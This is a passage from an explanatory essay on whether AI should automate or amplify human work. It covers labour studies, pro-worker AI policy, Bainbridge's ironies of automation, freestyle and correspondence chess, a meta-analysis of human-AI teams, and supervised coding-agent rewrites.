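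That pattern matches the one in the patents. But the decline began when ChatGPT had just appeared and few employers could have reorganized around it. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the early losses, although adjusting for each employer removes part of their effect.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had barely changed workers' earnings and hours in Denmark by 2024. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that seemed vulnerable to AI and linked the answers to official records. Many workers used chatbots and reported saving about 3 percent of their time. Both results could be right, because employers can hire fewer beginners without changing the average worker's pay much. We can't infer much from either study about the agents of 2026, which can complete far longer tasks than the chatbots these workers used.

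Evidence on AI that amplifies people is mostly about single employers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson describe a tool from the electrical company Schneider Electric that drafts maintenance recommendations for engineers to check and revise. It reportedly halved the time engineers spent on reports, but there are no data on its effect on their wages. A Chinese delivery platform gave couriers with impaired hearing a chatbot that converted speech to text and text to speech, so they could call customers. A 2025 study found that this eliminated the gap between their customer reviews and those of other couriers. The couriers with impaired hearing then outperformed the others, as their greater experience would suggest. The tool was simple, but the platform had left this obvious problem unsolved until 2024, which is consistent with the claim that companies neglect such products.

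### What counts as pro-worker

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want governments to encourage "pro-worker AI", which makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five kinds of technological change, of which only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously pro-worker. Technology that makes workers faster at what they already do may reduce the number an employer needs. Technology that lets less expert people do expert work helps them but exposes the experts to competition.

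In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans objects to the definition. He points out that expertise is expensive partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads an ability may make it less valuable. Universal schooling made reading and writing less valuable in this way, and nobody calls schooling anti-worker. He also complains that the proposed policies aren't based on a demonstrated market failure, whereas a tax on fossil fuels is based on the harm pollution causes.

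Gans is right about the definition, which would put policymakers in the odd position of protecting an expert's income from newly capable competitors. His second complaint is only partly fair, because unequal taxes and high-rent jobs are both specific reasons why prices might mislead an employer. But they support changes to taxes and wage bargaining more directly than they support grants for a favored type of AI. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also concede that there are no authoritative estimates of how much current AI investment goes to automation, and that pro-worker tools may simply be less profitable.

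Their examples show how hard it would be for a funding agency to identify such tools. One is an assistant that guides custodians with disabilities through their tasks and checks the results by camera. They consider this assistant potentially pro-worker, but not the app Amazon uses to direct and dismiss delivery drivers, though they guess that both use much the same technology. After the grant ended, an employer could turn the assistant into something like Amazon's app.

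### Where public money could make a difference

Federal agencies spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024, by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's count. Government insurance programs paid for $2.1 trillion of health care in 2023, about 700 times as much. The government could therefore do more as a customer than as a research sponsor, for instance by having Medicare cover care from nurse practitioners who use AI. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records from about 10 percent of American hospitals to nearly all of them within a decade. Many doctors complain that those records added to their clerical work, so buying power can spread a technology without ensuring it helps the people who use it.

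Research grants could still help, particularly for studying how to design AI that improves people's decisions, since some combinations of people and AI do worse than either alone. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also suggest prizes like DARPA's. DARPA's trial of the RADAR office assistant showed that a prize for amplification could be judged, but judging it would take more work than timing a race.

Another proposal would give workers more control over how companies use their expertise. Employers increasingly train AI on their own staff's work, which may let them do without those workers. This resembles record-playback, the method that Noble thought kept machinists in control. But a machinist had to make a new recording for each new part, while an AI model can apply what it learned from one expert to cases that expert never saw. A right to payment for the training data would help current experts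 but do less for people who enter the occupation later.

In their 2020 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues proposed an automation tax of 10.15 percent if other taxes could not change. A company would then automate a task only if doing so cut its costs by more than that, so the insurer would not replace its clerks to save 3 percent. They estimated that the tax would raise employment by 1.14 percent. Lawrence Katz, in another of the published comments, doubted that tax officials could tell which investments displace people. He added that driverless trucks might look like so-so automation at first but later create jobs by making it cheap to send fresh food long distances. In France, investment in automation had increased employment in industries that faced foreign competition, so a tax might reduce employment there. Zwick expected companies to relabel their machines to avoid the tax, as some already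 relabel parts of buildings to qualify for bonus depreciation.

A lower payroll tax would avoid most of these problems because officials would not have to decide which software automates and which amplifies. It would make workers cheaper relative to every machine. But it would also reduce the money that pays for Social Security and Medicare, and Congress would have to replace that money.

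## Whether people with machines do better than machines alone

An employer may automate a job because the machine does it better, regardless of taxes or wage bargaining. If machines usually did better, that could explain much of the investment in autonomy. Ashwin Parameswaran, who had worked in derivatives trading at investment banks, made a similar argument in Macroresilience's *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision*.

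### The operator who only watches

Parameswaran thought it was easy to see why ordinary consumers had not wanted a system as demanding as Engelbart's, since most photographers would rather buy an easy camera than learn to use a professional one. He found it harder to explain why professionals, who use the same tools every day, had not wanted a system that rewarded expertise. His answer was that employers want the best performance from the whole system, and the operator's skill is only part of that. They can often improve overall performance by building more knowledge into the machine and requiring less of the operator, who is then easier to replace. Banks had done this with derivatives by moving traders' knowledge of pricing into software.

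This explains how amplification could lose customers even if no one was prejudiced against it. It doesn't show that expert users with better tools would have done worse, because Parameswaran doesn't compare the banks' software with tools designed for expert traders. In a comment on the essay, Gene Golovchinsky added that a difficult task doesn't call for a difficult interface. Landing an aircraft takes great skill, which is a reason to make the instruments easier to use.

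Parameswaran also saw a problem with the trend he described. People still have to take over when an automated system fails, and by then they may lack the skill. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants that run under automatic control while an operator watches.

An experienced operator can move such a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching may perform like a novice. The operator also takes over only after something has gone wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual. Someone who hasn't been running the plant also doesn't know its current state in any detail. Operators who controlled plants by hand used to arrive up to half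 an hour before their shift to get a feel for what was happening.

Watching is also difficult, because even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Some managers made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

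Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators have the fewest chances to practice. A buyer could easily overlook the need for this training. Suppose a machine saves a company $1 million a year but fails once every ten years, and a failure costs $2 million with a skilled operator and $20 million with an unskilled one. The loss of skill then costs an average of $1.8 million a year, more than the machine saves, but in nine years out of ten the company's accounts would show only the saving.

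The objection is strongest where stopping is dangerous, such as in an aircraft in flight. Bainbridge thought a system should shut down automatically if it can do so safely and cheaply. She also did not argue for manual control in general. In one set of experiments she cited, people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had many other tasks. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her argument to office workers who monitor AI agents.

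### How chess players lost their edge

Chess has the longest record of people and machines competing together and separately. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Some years later, a $50 program could beat most grandmasters, he wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books). But a person and a program together could still play better than the program alone.

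The best evidence comes from "freestyle" chess tournaments, in which players could consult any programs they liked. A sponsor in Abu Dhabi paid for eight large ones between 2005 and 2008. Two American amateurs with three computers won the first, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from these events with 849 by programs playing alone in the same years. Regan evaluated the moves with a stronger program from 2013. Human-machine teams had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the 2013 program's choice of move, but their average error was slightly larger than that of the programs playing alone. By these measures, the teams' advantage was real but not overwhelming, though the 2013 program might have underrated good moves that it failed to find.

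Being good at chess did not make someone good at using a chess program. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, followed 112 players through conventional, team and program-only tournaments. In conventional games, a rating 183 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In team games, the effect of a player's rating almost disappeared. Some people were consistently better than others at working with programs, but this ability was unrelated to their chess rating, or even negatively related to it. This result fits well with Engelbart's belief that people must learn new skills to benefit from a powerful tool.

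By 2014 the teams' lead was small. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported on a tournament with 30 entrants after 18 of its 29 rounds. Teams had won 24 games against programs playing alone, lost 13 and drawn 59. They had played White, which moves first, in 54 of these 96 games, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. Against one private program running on very powerful hardware, they won four games and lost four.

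In one game from that tournament, Erdogan Günes, playing Black, trusted programs that rated a promising attack as no better than a draw, and traded pieces into an equal endgame. The attack would have won. His opponent, William Fuller, noticed it during the game because he was running a different program, Komodo. In later tests, one leading program found the winning move in three minutes, while another took 80 minutes to show any sign of it. A person who compared several programs could therefore find moves that one of them would miss, but would gain nothing by trusting the wrong one.

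Three years later the difference had almost disappeared. A player who posts as Ozymandias calculated performance ratings after 20 rounds of a $20,000 tournament. Among entrants with more than one game, *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* put the best program at 2600 and the best team at 2589. Teams eventually took the first two places, but in *$20,000 ICUC* Ozymandias called the gap between them and the best programs negligible and wrote that playing as a team had become "more a question of style than one of strength". So many games were drawn that a mouse slip could matter more than any idea a person contributed.

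Later evidence comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use programs. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, lists the results of the world championship finals.

| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43.3% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54.4% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74.3% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
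| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |

The drop in the 32nd final is misleading because one competitor lost 13 games. Only four of the other 123 games had a winner. A contributor to *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, counted 126 draws and no wins in the 33rd final. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, wrote that about 98 percent of games in many correspondence tournaments are drawn.

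Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, dates the change to the arrival of programs based on neural networks. Before that, he writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he could still win by out-researching his opponents. In one game, a published opening guide recommended castling, and the programs of the time also chose it because it kept an extra pawn. Edwards saw that castling led to a drawn endgame, and found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the programs to calculate. In the final he tried a similar slow plan and spent 37 moves inducing his opponent to advance one pawn. He had to abandon the plan because the rest of it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw.

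The human advantage in chess therefore shrank between 2008 and 2017, and had probably vanished at the highest level by the early 2020s. This supports the performance explanation, but chess has a ceiling that most work lacks. Perfect play very likely leads to a draw, so once programs play almost perfectly, no partner can improve their results. In science or product design, a better idea can always help.

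### A hundred experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for the same advantage in other tasks. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different kinds of task, they expressed each difference in average performance as Hedges' g, which divides the difference by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

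| Performance of people with AI | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks that required a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks that required creating something | +0.19 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

AI amplified people, who did much better with it than without it. But on average, whichever of the two was stronger did better alone than they did together. Only 34 results concerned creative tasks, so the gain there was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

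Two tasks from one study suggest why relative ability mattered so much. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, AI alone 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. When it was to identify birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

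The bird result also shows why better performance may not be enough to persuade employers to choose amplification. An employer who adds a person to the AI gains 17 percentage points of accuracy but has to pay a salary. That accuracy may be worth the salary when diagnosing a rare disease, but almost certainly not when sorting holiday photographs. The experiments measured performance but not cost, so they test only half of the performance explanation.

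They also tested a narrow range of partnerships. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but that is far too few experiments to establish an effect. Explaining the AI's reasoning or showing its confidence made no significant difference, though many researchers had hoped it would help. The analysis also left out tasks that people and AI can do only together, because there was no result from either working alone to compare with.

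Later research gives some reason to expect more from combinations of people and machines. The freestyle players had years to learn how to work with their machines, but *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments like these give participants too little opportunity to learn, so they can't adapt how they work with the AI.

Doctors and AI models do better together when their mistakes differ. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI were significantly more accurate than groups of only people or only AI, because the errors of people and AI tended to cancel out. This is good evidence that people can still contribute something AI lacks, but weaker evidence for amplification,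 because a hospital could combine the diagnoses by formula without leaving the initiative to any one doctor.

### Programmers and their agents

None of the 106 experiments involved anything like the coding agents of 2026. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the company did not later undo a larger share of them. But the developers could have met the target partly by splitting their work into smaller changes, and the share of changes undone reflects only faults that somebody noticed.

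Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported the findings in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

A simple calculation shows how both numbers could be true. Suppose that coding takes 36 of every 100 hours needed for a release, and that deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it take the other 64. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the 36 hours become about 13, and the release takes 77 hours instead of 100. The same staff can then produce 30 percent more releases. Real projects are less tidy, and 180 percent was the highest estimate, but speeding up one stage of a job always speeds up the whole job by less if people still do the other stages at the old speed.

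Such a bottleneck can justify investing in amplification, through tools that help people review code and decide what is worth building, or in autonomy, by trying to hand those stages to agents as well. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* favors full automation but predicts that many engineering jobs will remain after people stop writing code by hand. Compilers already write nearly all the instructions that computers execute, and they did not put programmers out of work.

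Some of the largest gains have come from projects in which one engineer supervised agents. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that the AI bill was about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

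These projects are strong evidence that agents can do a lot of work for one person, but rewriting suits agents unusually well. The old program already does what the new one should do, so engineers can compare the two and don't have to decide what users want. The projects also had no comparison group in which agents worked without the engineer, so the results can't show how much the supervision contributed.

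The engineer on the Bun project also had the problem Bainbridge described. To read the original program in 11 days, the engineer would have had to read nearly 49,000 lines a day, or about 100 a minute for eight hours. No one could examine code closely at that speed, so the engineer had to judge most of it by its results. If engineers stop reading and writing code, they may also lose the knowledge they need to find faults that the tests miss. An 11-day project is too short to show whether that happens.

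### The argument that full automation is inevitable

The founders of Mechanize think the choice between autonomous agents and tools for people is an illusion. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) concede that AI will assist workers at first, because its abilities are limited. But they believe people can only hasten or delay the arrival of systems able to replace workers entirely, not prevent it.

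One argument starts from the claim that people don't control the order in which they discover technologies, because each invention depends on earlier ones. Its evidence includes inventions that several people made at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminum in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. Societies with no contact have also arrived at similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, both the Spanish and the Aztecs had irrigation, currency and professional armies.

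These examples show that an invention often appears soon after it becomes possible. They are weaker evidence about which of several possible inventions will get funding for further development. Record-playback and numerical control were both possible in the late 1940s, but the Air Force paid to develop only numerical control. The examples also include only technologies that people built. Technologies that nobody pursued leave few records, so a list of famous inventions will make history look more predetermined than it was.

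Barnett and his colleagues then argue that societies can't give up a technology that offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute. They say nuclear power could be limited because coal, gas and other fuels were available. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from reaching competitors, and the United States failed to restrict strong encryption. Barnett and his colleagues accept human cloning as a counterexample, but a weak one, because any competitive benefit would take decades to appear.

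Nuclear weapons are weaker evidence than Barnett and his colleagues suggest. Only nine countries have them, though many others could have built them, so treaties and alliances have evidently affected who has the technology. Barnett and his colleagues accept that governments may delay or regulate a technology, and a 30-year delay would last most of a person's career. Their claim about the distant future could therefore be true even if sponsors greatly influence what people use in the meantime.

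Finally, they argue that full automation offers such an advantage. They compare a cleaner with a better vacuum to a robot that cleans alone. However good the vacuum is, each room still needs a person, while a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job, because a machine could in principle do any task.

This is their best argument, and the studies of programmers lend it some support, since the stages people still do by hand seem to limit the gains. But a machine that can do a task won't necessarily do it more cheaply. Bainbridge expected people to remain involved in automated systems partly because some tasks aren't worth the cost of automating and the public won't accept certain risks without a person present. Cleaning is also an easy case, because almost everyone agrees on what a clean room is. In work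 where people disagree about the goal, someone still has to choose it, however many machines are available.

Mechanize sells training environments for AI, so its founders have a commercial interest in persuading people that automation is coming, though that doesn't make them wrong. *human agency at stake*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency.

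### What unequal investment does to the evidence

Suppose sponsors spend $9 billion on autonomous systems and $1 billion on tools for people, and the autonomous systems then perform better. Autonomy may have been the better investment, or it may have performed better because it received nine times as much money. A company choosing between the finished products doesn't need to know which is true. Someone trying to explain the funding does, because in the second case the better performance resulted from the sponsors' preference and can't explain that preference.

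Amplification as a whole may not have received less money than autonomy, given what companies have spent on word processors, spreadsheets and the Web. There is better evidence that one part of amplification was neglected, research on how a person and a capable AI should share a task. Only three of the 106 experiments tested a planned division of work, and AI companies train their models mainly on tasks that a model can finish alone. Poor designs may therefore explain the poor average result for combinations.

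Chess is the best reason to doubt that more investment would have changed the outcome. Freestyle players chose their own programs, hardware and methods, competed for substantial prizes and had years of practice, yet their advantage over programs playing alone still shrank as the programs improved. But developers mostly worked on getting the programs to find the best move, and much less often on helping a person see what the program had missed.

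Investment in AI can also affect the results of both machines alone and people with machines, because a better model can be used either way. In the bird experiment, people were more accurate than the AI, and the two together were more accurate than either alone. If a new model identified 95 percent of the birds correctly, people would become the weaker partner, and the other experiments suggest that adding them might then reduce accuracy. Better training or a better division of the task might prevent that, but developing either would take funding.

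A fairer test would give two teams equal budgets, one to improve an agent that works alone and the other to improve a person's tools and training. It would then compare the agent with the person on the same tasks, including a few rare failures, and count wages as a cost. DARPA's trial of the RADAR office assistant came fairly close, but it did not test a machine working alone or compare the development costs of the two approaches.
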